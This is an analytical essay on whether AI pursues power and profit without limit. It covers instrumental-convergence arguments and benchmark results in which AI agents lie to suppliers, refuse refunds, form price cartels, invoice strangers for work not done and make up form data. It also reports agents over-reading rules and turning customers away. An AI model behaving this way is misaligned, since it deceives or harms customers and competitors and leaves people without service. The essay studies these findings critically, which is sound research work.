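Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if at least 1,000 paperclips exist at the end of the year and 0 otherwise. It has counted 1,000 but may have miscounted, so it puts the chance of success at 99 per cent. If it stops now, its expected utility is 0.99. More cameras, spare wire and a second factory could raise that to 0.999. The gain is only 0.009, but nothing else counts in its utility function, so it prefers to get them. Reducing the remaining doubt tenfold again would add 0.0009, and the next tenfold reduction 0.00009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the AI keeps seeking resources long after its owner has enough paperclips.

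Small changes to the assumptions remove this incentive to keep expanding. If each round of expansion carries a penalty of 0.001, the first round is still worthwhile but the second isn't, so the AI stops. People might also notice the second factory, shut the AI down and scrap its paperclips. If the risk of that is 0.5 per cent, expanding gives a chance of success of 0.995 × 0.999, or about 99.4 per cent, which is still better than stopping. At a risk of 1 per cent, the chance falls to 98.9 per cent, and the AI does better not to expand. The break-even risk is about 0.9 per cent.

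A weak machine with this goal therefore has good reason to behave, but loses that reason once nobody can stop it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a compatible conclusion in a more general framework. He found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thought it might predict little, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

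The example also assumes that the AI considers every plan open to it. A system that decides only where to bend the wire would never consider building a second factory. The example further assumes that the AI's utility depends only on how the world ends up, not on how it got there.

### Whether consistency leads to grasping

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged that last assumption in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He pointed out that even a robot that only twitches can perfectly maximise expected utility, if its utility function assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches at every moment and 0 to all others. A similar function can be written for any behaviour, so the theorem doesn't rule any out. To conclude that a machine will gather resources, we must also assume that it cares about outcomes of a fairly simple kind, which doesn't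 follow from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) extended the criticism. Every agent counts as coherent if preferences can range over whole histories, but if they can range only over momentary states of the world, some sensible agents count as incoherent, such as a person who takes a round trip because she enjoys the ride.

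Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, replied in 2021 that the arguments still describe a pressure. An agent that wastes resources by its own standards has a reason to change, and its makers have a reason to replace it. This seems right, and it makes the argument one about markets rather than mathematics. Customers won't pay for a robot that twitches. They want parcels delivered and bugs fixed, so developers train systems to bring about these simple outcomes in the world. But customers also care how the work gets done, and they will stop using a delivery robot that knocks down pedestrians.

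In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give instrumental convergence a more rigorous basis. Their core argument relies on counting. Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it choose among nine others. If we assign ten different values to the ten states at random, then nine times out of ten the machine must stay on to reach the state with the highest value. Most goals defined this way therefore favour staying on, even though none of them includes survival as an aim.

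The argument depends on whether real goals resemble randomly chosen ones. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepted that assumption for the sake of argument. He found that agents with random desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and keep more options open later. He found no such tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concluded that the results only weakly support a forecast of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise argues that neither the informal defences nor theorems like Turner's establish a version of the thesis strong enough to show that AI threatens human existence.

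Assuming that an AI's desires are random may make the sceptics' case look stronger than it is, though. A random goal is as likely to call for an empty warehouse as a full one, but the goals that companies give to AI are mostly about getting more done, and money and computing power help with nearly all of those.

### Services and satisficers

The engineer Eric Drexler questioned whether superintelligence would be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described a large collection of AI services, each doing a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, within a set budget and time. Even AI research could become a set of services, so progress could speed up sharply without any single machine that had plans for the world.

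The essayist Gwern Branwen had already given the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that buyers will prefer a system that acts for itself because it doesn't have to wait for a person to approve each step. The agents now on sale act on their own for hours, as Branwen expected, but mostly on assignments that end, as Drexler hoped.

Economics also supplied an alternative to the maximiser. Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics and co-wrote one of the first AI programs, observed that people and firms usually search until they find an option that is good enough, rather than look for the best one. He called this satisficing. An AI that needed only a 95 per cent chance of having made 1,000 paperclips would not build another factory to raise that chance above 99 per cent.

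A plan to seize a continent's wire supply also meets the 95 per cent threshold, and a satisficer has no reason to prefer the milder plan. Jessica Taylor proposed a way round this in *Quantilizers* (2016). Her agent picks at random from, say, the best tenth of the plans that a person might ordinarily choose. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as it would be if a person were choosing, so if people would pick a disastrous plan once in a million tries, the agent will pick it at most ten times in a million. The method gives up some performance for that guarantee, and it would be hard to persuade companies in a competitive market to accept the loss.

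### What came over from economics

The limitless machine does have a precursor in economics, but it hardly came from Silicon Valley. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published at Princeton before the transistor was invented. Their agent doesn't belong to one political side either. Economists who want heavy taxes on pollution use it as readily as those who oppose them, and the Polish socialist Oskar Lange used standard price theory in the 1930s to argue that a planned economy could work. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander named two more processes that push relentlessly towards one result: evolution towards reproduction, and politics towards getting elected.

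A consumer in an economics textbook has a budget, faces prices and lives among people about as powerful as she is, so she stops buying when her money runs out. Omohundro removed these limits by considering what a machine with the same appetite would do if it could outgrow them all. This is a deliberate thought experiment about a very powerful agent, and readers can follow it without knowing anything about venture capital.

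Critics have a better case against what the model leaves out. The condition about gambles implies that the agent will accept some risk of any loss, however terrible, for any gain, however small. If a woman prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, there must be some risk of death small enough for her to accept for the second dollar. Most of us do take such risks when we cross the road to a cheaper shop. But people also treat some duties as non-negotiable, and duties of that kind might restrain a machine. A theorist who starts from this agent excludes them by assumption. This objection concerns the theory's content rather than its origins, so it avoids the genetic fallacy. It doesn't show that machines will be safe, because somebody still has to build the duties in.

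### A vending machine and a bank balance

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, gives them a simulated vending machine to run. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the first version, in which a typical failure had little to do with greed. In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived. It failed to fill the machine, looked for a support team that didn't exist and sent out a notice that the business was closing. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. Staff talked it into discounts, and it sold metal cubes at a loss.

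Newer models have since replaced those. In the current version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has one simulated year. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and receives refund requests from customers. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The pitch costs $2 a day, and a model that misses the fee for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Andon Labs tells each model to maximise profit and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". BusinessDay reported that in an early 2026 run, Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to do whatever it takes.

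Andon Labs asked the models to make money in these tests, so their pursuit of it is not a discovery about AI. Haggling and charging what customers will bear are ordinary ways to do that. Lying to suppliers is different because nobody asked for it, though nobody penalised it either. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) gives average balances over six solo runs per model. The conduct described below comes from both solo runs and competitive games, in which several models run vending machines at the same location.

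| Model | Average balance after a solo year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol (OpenAI) | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods that it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; made hiding duplicate shipments a policy |
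| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; rejected collusion about thirty times |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that a previous distributor had charged the lower prices. In another run, it claimed a price of $1.00 for sodas that were costing it $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price.

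So lying sometimes made money, but the model that ended with the most money didn't lie. Similarly, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across six competitive games, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund emails because it saw no clear penalty. The models could also report problems to a simulated management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody stepped in.

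All these models received the same order, so the order can't explain why one lied and another didn't. Their training must account for much of the difference. Anthropic's Opus 5 formed cartels in every game, while Opus 5.5 formed none. The newer model also earned less in solo runs, but honesty with rivals about prices can't have caused that, because a solo run has no rivals.

A cleaner experiment would give the same models the same machine but tell half of them to serve customers well and cover their costs. If that half stopped lying, it would show that the original instruction had caused the lies. Some related evidence suggests that such wording helps. TechRepublic describes a test of AI managers, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a clear instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model.

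### Cartels and quiet collusion

In the competitive games, models have committed some of the misconduct most typical of business. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 agreed a price with its rivals, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and threatened a price war against anyone who broke the agreement. It noted that the simulation allowed messages between competitors and that no rule seemed to forbid coordination. When it declined to collude, it usually mentioned possible punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given integrity as its reason.

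Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 colluded more than Opus 4.8 in other business simulations, with cartels in 9 of 12 runs compared with 4 of 12. The sample is small, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also wrote roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude, though its rate of emails about coordination was still more than double that of Opus 4.8.

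Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" but later in the same run considered a pricing agreement that could pass as market stabilisation. Its awareness of the simulation makes the result hard to interpret, since a person who cheats at Monopoly may be honest at work. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what does the most harm.

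A cartel doesn't fit the picture of a company that destroys every rival, because its members need one another to stay in business and keep prices up. Fable 5 came closer to Chiang's monopolist when it planned to become a competitor's supplier and then dictate that competitor's prices, but it finished behind both opponents in that contest.

Pricing programs can also collude without exchanging a word. Suppose that *n* identical sellers share a monopoly profit Π in each period. One of them could undercut the rest and take almost all of Π once, after which a price war would leave everybody with nothing. If a seller values next period's profit at a fraction δ of this period's, going along with the high price is worth (Π/*n*) ÷ (1 − δ), and cheating is worth Π. The high price therefore holds when

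δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Collusion requires a δ of at least 0.5 with two sellers and at least 0.8 with five, so it is easier when sellers are patient and there are few of them. The result doesn't depend on the sellers' character or on whether they are people.

*Institutional AI* (2026) traces the experimental work back through two decades of learning programs. In the best-known study, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), simple learning programs reached prices above the competitive level by trial and error, without communicating or being told to collude. They punished a price cut with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to the high price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), in its account of later work by Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer, notes that such programs need long training and that a smarter competitor may exploit them. Fish and her colleagues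 tested language models, which need no such training. They told the models to pursue long-run profit without mentioning collusion, and prices still rose above the competitive level. Changing seemingly innocent phrases in the instructions altered how far prices rose.

Because real sellers differ more than sellers in a laboratory, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) examines whether collusion survives when the agents differ in patience and in other respects. The formula above gives one reason to doubt that it does, since a single impatient seller has an incentive to undercut the others. According to the paper, there is little public data because companies have only recently begun using language models to set prices.

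### Training models to win customers and votes

The vending tests show what models do when someone tells them to make money. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when competition shapes the model itself. They named the effect after a 2014 essay by Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice what they value.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for three tasks: selling electronics, campaigning for real political candidates and posting about the news. For each product, a model wrote two pitches. A larger model, playing 20 customers with different personalities, commented on both and chose between them. They then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Another AI system checked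 the messages for harmful content before and after training.

These results are for the version with comments. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against its earlier version exceeded 50%, in percentage points.

| Job and model | Gain | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
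| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's most striking headline figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of its social media posts. In Llama's sales pitches, misrepresentation rose by only about three pitches in a thousand. Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers, so competition does not always make models less accurate. Under the simpler training, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by more than half, although it gained almost nothing in sales.

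Still, harm increased in most of the comparisons, even though El and Zou had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. The training rewarded something else. Before training, the model's description of a sports watch case didn't specify the material. Afterwards it praised the case's soft silicone, which the product description doesn't mention. The simulated customers liked the detail and couldn't check it. The improvement in sales did carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they too were judging only text on a screen. A seller would learn something different if customers returned cases that didn't match their descriptions.

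### Businesses with real money

Agents do much worse outside the simulator. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an order to make as much money as possible within 72 hours. They earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, then began invoicing strangers for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the agents' invoices, which totalled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and bombarded them with messages.

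The order to make money explains why these agents looked for customers, but it hardly explains why almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the three days. One slept for more than 40 hours without a break. A maximiser of the kind Omohundro described would have used that time to pursue its goal.

*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents behave when their businesses are failing. Many of the simulated companies went bankrupt, and the pressure to recover losses could change which tools the agents chose, sometimes leading them to criminal ones such as the dark web. This matters more because agents can be bad at business. *AutoVend* (October 2026) found that four out of five agents did worse at running a network of vending machines than a simple set of stock-keeping rules.

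In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, all 15 online businesses lost money (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five companies on 30 November with $1,000 apiece. This time Andon Labs set limits on conduct as well as a goal. The agents couldn't approach strangers, had to make refunds easy and had to deliver within 24 hours.

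Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly energy reports for builders and printed funeral programmes, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203 per business. It refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon lost $256 per business and twice made up birth dates without being instructed to.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first of the three models, losing only $89 per business over 77 hours. It sold nothing, spent little on advertising, declined to accept websites' terms of service on a company's behalf, and turned away customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. A profit maximiser that expected to lose money on every sale would also have sold nothing.

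## Growth without limit when machines replace labour

The AI agents in Andon Labs' latest test couldn't make a profit from energy reports and funeral programmes. Forecasters of superintelligence nevertheless describe an economy in which machines do every job and output grows by 30 per cent a year or more, which is usually called explosive growth. At 30 per cent, an economy doubles in less than three years. According to *AI and Our Economic Future*, by the economist Charles Jones (2026), the American economy has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a rate at which it doubles every 35 years.

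Chiang thought technologists expect AI to grow exponentially because their own companies try to. Economic theory gives them a separate reason. An economy can keep using its savings to build machines, but a shortage of workers eventually makes extra machines less useful. An AI that could do any job would end that shortage. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* sets out the related argument behind Ray Kurzweil's forecast: incomes rise mainly with labour productivity, productivity rises mainly with technology, and an AGI could improve itself. Companies have a more direct interest in replacing labour. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) says they stand to gain a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion of yearly output.

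### Capital with and without workers

Economists describe what an economy can make with a production function. A common one is

*Y* = *A* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3)

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 per cent. As the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put it, a third hammer is less useful than the first two to someone with two hands (Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*).

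Capital grows when people save more than enough to replace what wears out:

growth of capital = *s* × *Y*/*K* − δ

Here *s* is the share of output that people save and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose *s* is 30 per cent, δ is 5 per cent and yearly output is a third of the capital stock. Capital then grows by 5 per cent a year. Once it has doubled, with the same workers and technology, the ratio of output to capital has dropped to 0.21 and capital grows by only 1.3 per cent a year. Growth stops when the ratio reaches one sixth, and after that only better technology can make people richer.

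If machines can do all the work, labour drops out of the equation and output is simply proportional to capital, *Y* = *AK*. The ratio of output to capital stays at *A* however many machines people build, so output grows at

*g* = *sA* − δ

With the same savings and depreciation, this economy grows by 5 per cent a year for ever if the ratio is 0.33. If the ratio is 1, so that a million dollars' worth of equipment makes a million dollars' worth of goods each year, it grows by 25 per cent. Most of the difference between forecasts of brisk and explosive growth can therefore come from this ratio, and nobody knows what it would be in an economy of robots.

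Technology would presumably go on improving too. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show that growth then keeps accelerating, because each advance raises the return on all savings. If *A* starts at a third and grows by 2 per cent a year, annual output growth rises from 7 per cent in the first year to 17 per cent after 35 years and 37 per cent after 70. They call this a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at any date.

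### When the equation reaches infinity

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date. Aghion and colleagues get this result when machines take over research as well, provided that existing ideas help to produce new ones. A simplified version shows why. Suppose that a richer economy runs more AI researchers, so that the growth rate is itself proportional to output:

d*Y*/d*t* = *cY*², which gives *Y* = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *cY*₀*t*)

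This is the same equation as the one for self-improving AI, with output in place of capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, output first doubles after 25 years and becomes infinite in year 50.

An infinite answer means that the equation leaves out something that matters. An hour before the end of year 50, the economy would have to double in the next 30 minutes, which is less time than concrete takes to set. Energy, raw materials and the time it takes to build a factory would have slowed growth long before then, so year 50 is not a forecast. Those limits might take over at 10 per cent growth or at 1,000 per cent.

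In Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), output never becomes infinite. His model assumes that AGI can do any job if it has enough computing power, or compute, and output eventually grows as fast as compute. If AI also does the research, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. With compute growing by 20 per cent a year and a β of 2, output grows by 30 per cent. Restrepo concludes that AGI need not bring a growth explosion, because that would require explosive growth in compute. But he assumes a steady growth rate for compute instead of explaining it. If people spent a fixed share of output on chips at a constant price, a richer economy would buy more of them, and output in his model would also reach infinity.

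### Tasks that hold back the rest

Many economists doubt that machines will take over the last few tasks quickly, and they have an argument that those few tasks matter enormously. It depends on how well plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is below one, no amount of accounting can make up for a lack of plumbing. At a value of 0.5, the arithmetic is simple:

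*Y* = 1 ÷ Σ (*w*ᵢ ÷ *x*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the initial share of task *i* in the economy and *x*ᵢ is how much of it gets done, compared with the start. Imagine that people do everything at first, and that machines then do some of the tasks in unlimited quantities for nothing.

| Share of tasks that machines take over | Output if the displaced workers stay idle | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
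|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times the old level | 1.04 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

Even an economy that became a hundred times as rich would then stop growing. Only the last row has no such limit. The right-hand column also suggests how growth could have stayed so steady through two centuries of automation. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks every year, output rises by about 2 per cent a year indefinitely. In a fuller simulation by Aghion and colleagues based on this principle, the share of tasks done by machines approached 100 per cent, yet growth settled at a constant rate. Workers kept about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they still did were essential and expensive.

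Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet we aren't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. That example is becoming dated, since AI systems that prove hard theorems already make many such decisions themselves. Jones calls the tasks that still hold back output "weak links", and he expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. He adds that weak links could bring forward the dangers of AI even while delaying its benefits, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break only one link, such as the financial system.

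Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines improving at their historical pace. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call heroic. In their simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry.

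Those two results differ so much that choosing between them matters more than the model. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes much slower figures from an earlier draft, with output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, cites 13 per cent growth by 2040 as the fastest case but expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones allows for. The mathematics of weak links can't settle that disagreement, because it shows how a slow task would affect growth but not how long any task will stay slow.

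A task that only people can do isn't necessarily a weak link, either. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. An economy can't keep growing without more energy, but it can grow while the number of live concerts stays the same. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may keep doing some of it alongside them. Trammell and Patel likewise say that full automation requires an alternative that customers like enough not to shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful, rather than a robot to replace every musician. Whether customers would like it that much depends on their tastes as well as on engineering.

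In their 2023 review *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI assessed nine objections to explosive growth. They thought most of the obstacles raised were unlikely to prevent it on their own. They judged such growth plausible if AI could replace most human labour, but thought high confidence unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how soon physical bottlenecks would limit growth.

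### What the growth figures show so far

William Nordhaus, whose estimate of innovators' profits Andreessen borrowed, proposed checking the theory against ordinary economic statistics. He reasoned in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015) that if a growth explosion were near, productivity growth should be rising and capital should be taking a growing share of income. Most of the signs he looked for were missing, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

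Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically ranged between 20 and 40 per cent. Trammell and Patel report that it recently reached 44 per cent in the American nonfarm business sector, but add that the share for the economy as a whole is lower and has changed less. Weaker competition or cheaper labour abroad could also raise capital's share, so a rise is poor evidence that AI is the cause.

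Growth has stayed near its long-run rate of about 2 per cent. Forecasts for the next decade vary widely, even among economists who don't expect explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.7. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will keep improving very rapidly but expects a modest effect on the whole economy in the medium term.

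These figures are compatible with a later explosion in growth, since growth in the weak-links models stays ordinary until very late. This also makes the theory hard to test, because supporters can attribute slow growth to the tasks AI cannot yet do, however many it has already learned. A burst of growth would be ambiguous too, because building data centres adds to output immediately, whether or not the AI in them makes anyone more productive.

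### Wages and the ownership of machines

Restrepo argues, against a common assumption, that wages would not fall to zero even if machines could do everything, as long as compute is scarce. If the compute needed to replace an accountant costs $10 an hour, an employer will pay her up to $10 an hour. He also offers a proof that total wages could not fall below their level before AGI. Workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so if they don't move there in a competitive economy, they must be earning at least as much where they are. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose badly. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that it fails if the zone has to compete with machines for anything else, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy.

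Labour's share of income would still shrink towards nothing. Suppose that replicating all human work takes 10²⁶ operations a second. Once machines can perform that many, workers receive at most half of all income, and after machine capacity grows another hundredfold, they receive about 1 per cent. Workers could still get richer as their share shrinks. In the earlier example, where output grows by 30 per cent a year, Restrepo's equations imply that wages grow by 10 per cent a year, doubling about every seven years.

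Trammell and Patel ask who would own the rest. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when machines were of little use without workers and adding more of them drove down the return. In the same way, if the owners of a desert's few oases keep digging new ones, water becomes so cheap that their total income falls and everyone else benefits. But if machines need no workers, their owners can keep adding more without driving down the return.

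A small difference in saving rates would then matter much more. Take two families with equal fortunes, one of which saves 90 per cent of its investment income and the other 80 per cent. After 50 years, the family that saves more is 27 per cent richer if the return is 5 per cent a year, and 2.8 times as rich if the return is 25 per cent.

Ownership of capital is already very unequal. Of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, the richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Poorer families' wealth is often in a house, which Trammell and Patel consider almost useless for benefiting from automation. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies sell shares only to large private investors for years. Poor countries usually catch up by bringing in foreign machines for their underused workers to operate, and they would lose that route. Patel expects the descendants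 of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up "controlling all the galaxies". He and Trammell see a worldwide progressive tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replied that labour's share could fall a long way without reaching zero, since capital's share might level off at 70 or 80 per cent of income. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people or capital must grow for ever, which requires *sA* to stay above depreciation, δ. Rapid progress makes that harder because it raises δ by making last year's machines obsolete. He thinks cutting-edge AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year. That rate would reduce growth to zero in the economy that was growing by 25 per cent.

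That calculation is too pessimistic, because a chip that loses resale value when a better model appears still does as much computing as before. Its owner bears the loss, but the same progress lets the next investor buy more computing for the same money. Albrecht is more convincing when he says that the whole argument depends on returns staying high for ever, at levels of capital nobody can picture. He also expects workers to bear much of a capital tax while labour still matters, since savers would respond by investing in fewer machines.

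Ben Thompson made a different objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He asks why it would matter who owns the robots if machines can do everything and everyone can therefore have everything. He doesn't explain how someone with no shares and little to sell would get the robots to work for her. His other points are stronger. Farming employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and 1 per cent two centuries later, and people found new work that nobody had imagined. He thinks they will still want things made by other people. He also doubts that such capable AI would stay under human control and respect the property law of 2025. A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay shared that doubt, predicting that AIs would come to own the capital and that the human share would fall to roughly zero.

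### Growth that benefits nobody

In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), the economist Pascal Stiefenhofer treats AGI as both a worker and an owner. He worries that because most people's claim on what an economy produces rests on their work, they would lose economic rights as well as income if nobody needed that work. He proposes a "power shift" index, the fraction of all income that goes to AGI labour and AGI capital. However, his simplest model doesn't show this shift. In that model, the technology fixes the index, which stays the same however many AGI workers there are, and each extra AGI worker raises human wages. People lose out only if the technology changes to give their work less weight. The index also counts income as the AGI's own, although today an AI's earnings belong to the company that runs it, and whether the AGI or the company is in charge matters a great deal to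 everyone else.

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, rejects growth as a measure of success. He takes the fusion of superintelligence and unlimited capitalism more literally than Chiang, who doesn't share his view that such a machine could exist. Pueyo's thought experiment assumes that engineers have solved the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals people give it, and that governments leave markets almost entirely alone. Superintelligence therefore serves the market perfectly, and Pueyo asks what happens to human beings.

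He assumes that competition favours the firms that grow fastest, and that firms grow by keeping their earnings. Those earnings are what is left of output after four deductions:

retained earnings = output − wages − (payments to owners + depreciation) − taxes

Firms that cut any of these grow faster than firms that don't. Wages drop to what a worker needs to survive, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Governments end up serving the market. Owners lose as well, because paying them slows a firm's growth. Suppose two firms start at the same size and each earn 25 per cent a year on their capital, but one reinvests everything while the other pays two fifths of its earnings to shareholders. After 20 years the first is more than five times as large as the second. Pueyo expects firms with no human owners to win eventually, selling equipment to one another in an economy that grows but serves no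 purpose.

This takes the selection argument to its limit, and it requires neither a greedy founder nor a disobedient machine. Pueyo finds some hope in it, because the rich would have as much reason as anyone to change course. But shareholders can vote for dividends and replace directors, and a firm that promised never to pay anyone would struggle to raise money at the start. His conclusion holds only if shareholders have already lost those powers. He makes that easier by assuming almost no political resistance, so the thought experiment describes where unrestrained competition would lead but not how likely people are to allow it.

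Pueyo's point about scarcity is harder to dismiss. Nick Bostrom had suggested that in an astronomically rich economy even a tiny share of income would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that if growth is mostly in virtual services, while food still needs land and energy that machines also use, a tiny share might not buy enough to eat. Restrepo's proof about wages fails in this situation. Waste heat also limits growth in physical production. People now use about one six-thousandth as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. If energy use rose by 25 per cent a year along with output, waste heat would match the absorbed sunlight in about 40 years. Pueyo accepts that output measured in money could keep rising after that, for example through online trade, but doubts that people would be any better off.

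He recommends degrowth, a deliberate move to a smaller economy in which sharing and sufficiency matter more than expansion and markets are under democratic control. Nearly every country would have to adopt it. Trammell and Patel warn that under full automation, the country that attracts the most capital could soon outgrow the rest of the world combined. If a country with 5 per cent of world output grew by 25 per cent a year while all the others grew by 2 per cent, its output would exceed their combined output in about 15 years.

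## How the search for investment shapes the promise

Pueyo's firms eventually pay for their own growth and no longer need shareholders. Companies developing AI today are far from funding themselves, because they have to commit money to chips and data centres years before the systems they train there can earn it back. To raise that money, they have to tell investors what those systems will be worth. Chiang traced Silicon Valley's picture of superintelligence to the temperament of its founders, but some of it may come from how investors value start-ups.

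### A small chance of a trillion dollars

Suppose one plan has an even chance of producing a company worth $10 billion. Another will almost certainly fail but has a 1 per cent chance of producing a company worth $1 trillion.

0.5 × $10 billion = $5 billion

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

The second plan is less likely to succeed, but its expected value is twice as high. A founder with only one career might sensibly prefer the first plan, while a fund that holds stakes in many companies can take the risk of the second. The fund's partners can accept this calculation even if they believe that superintelligence will probably never arrive.

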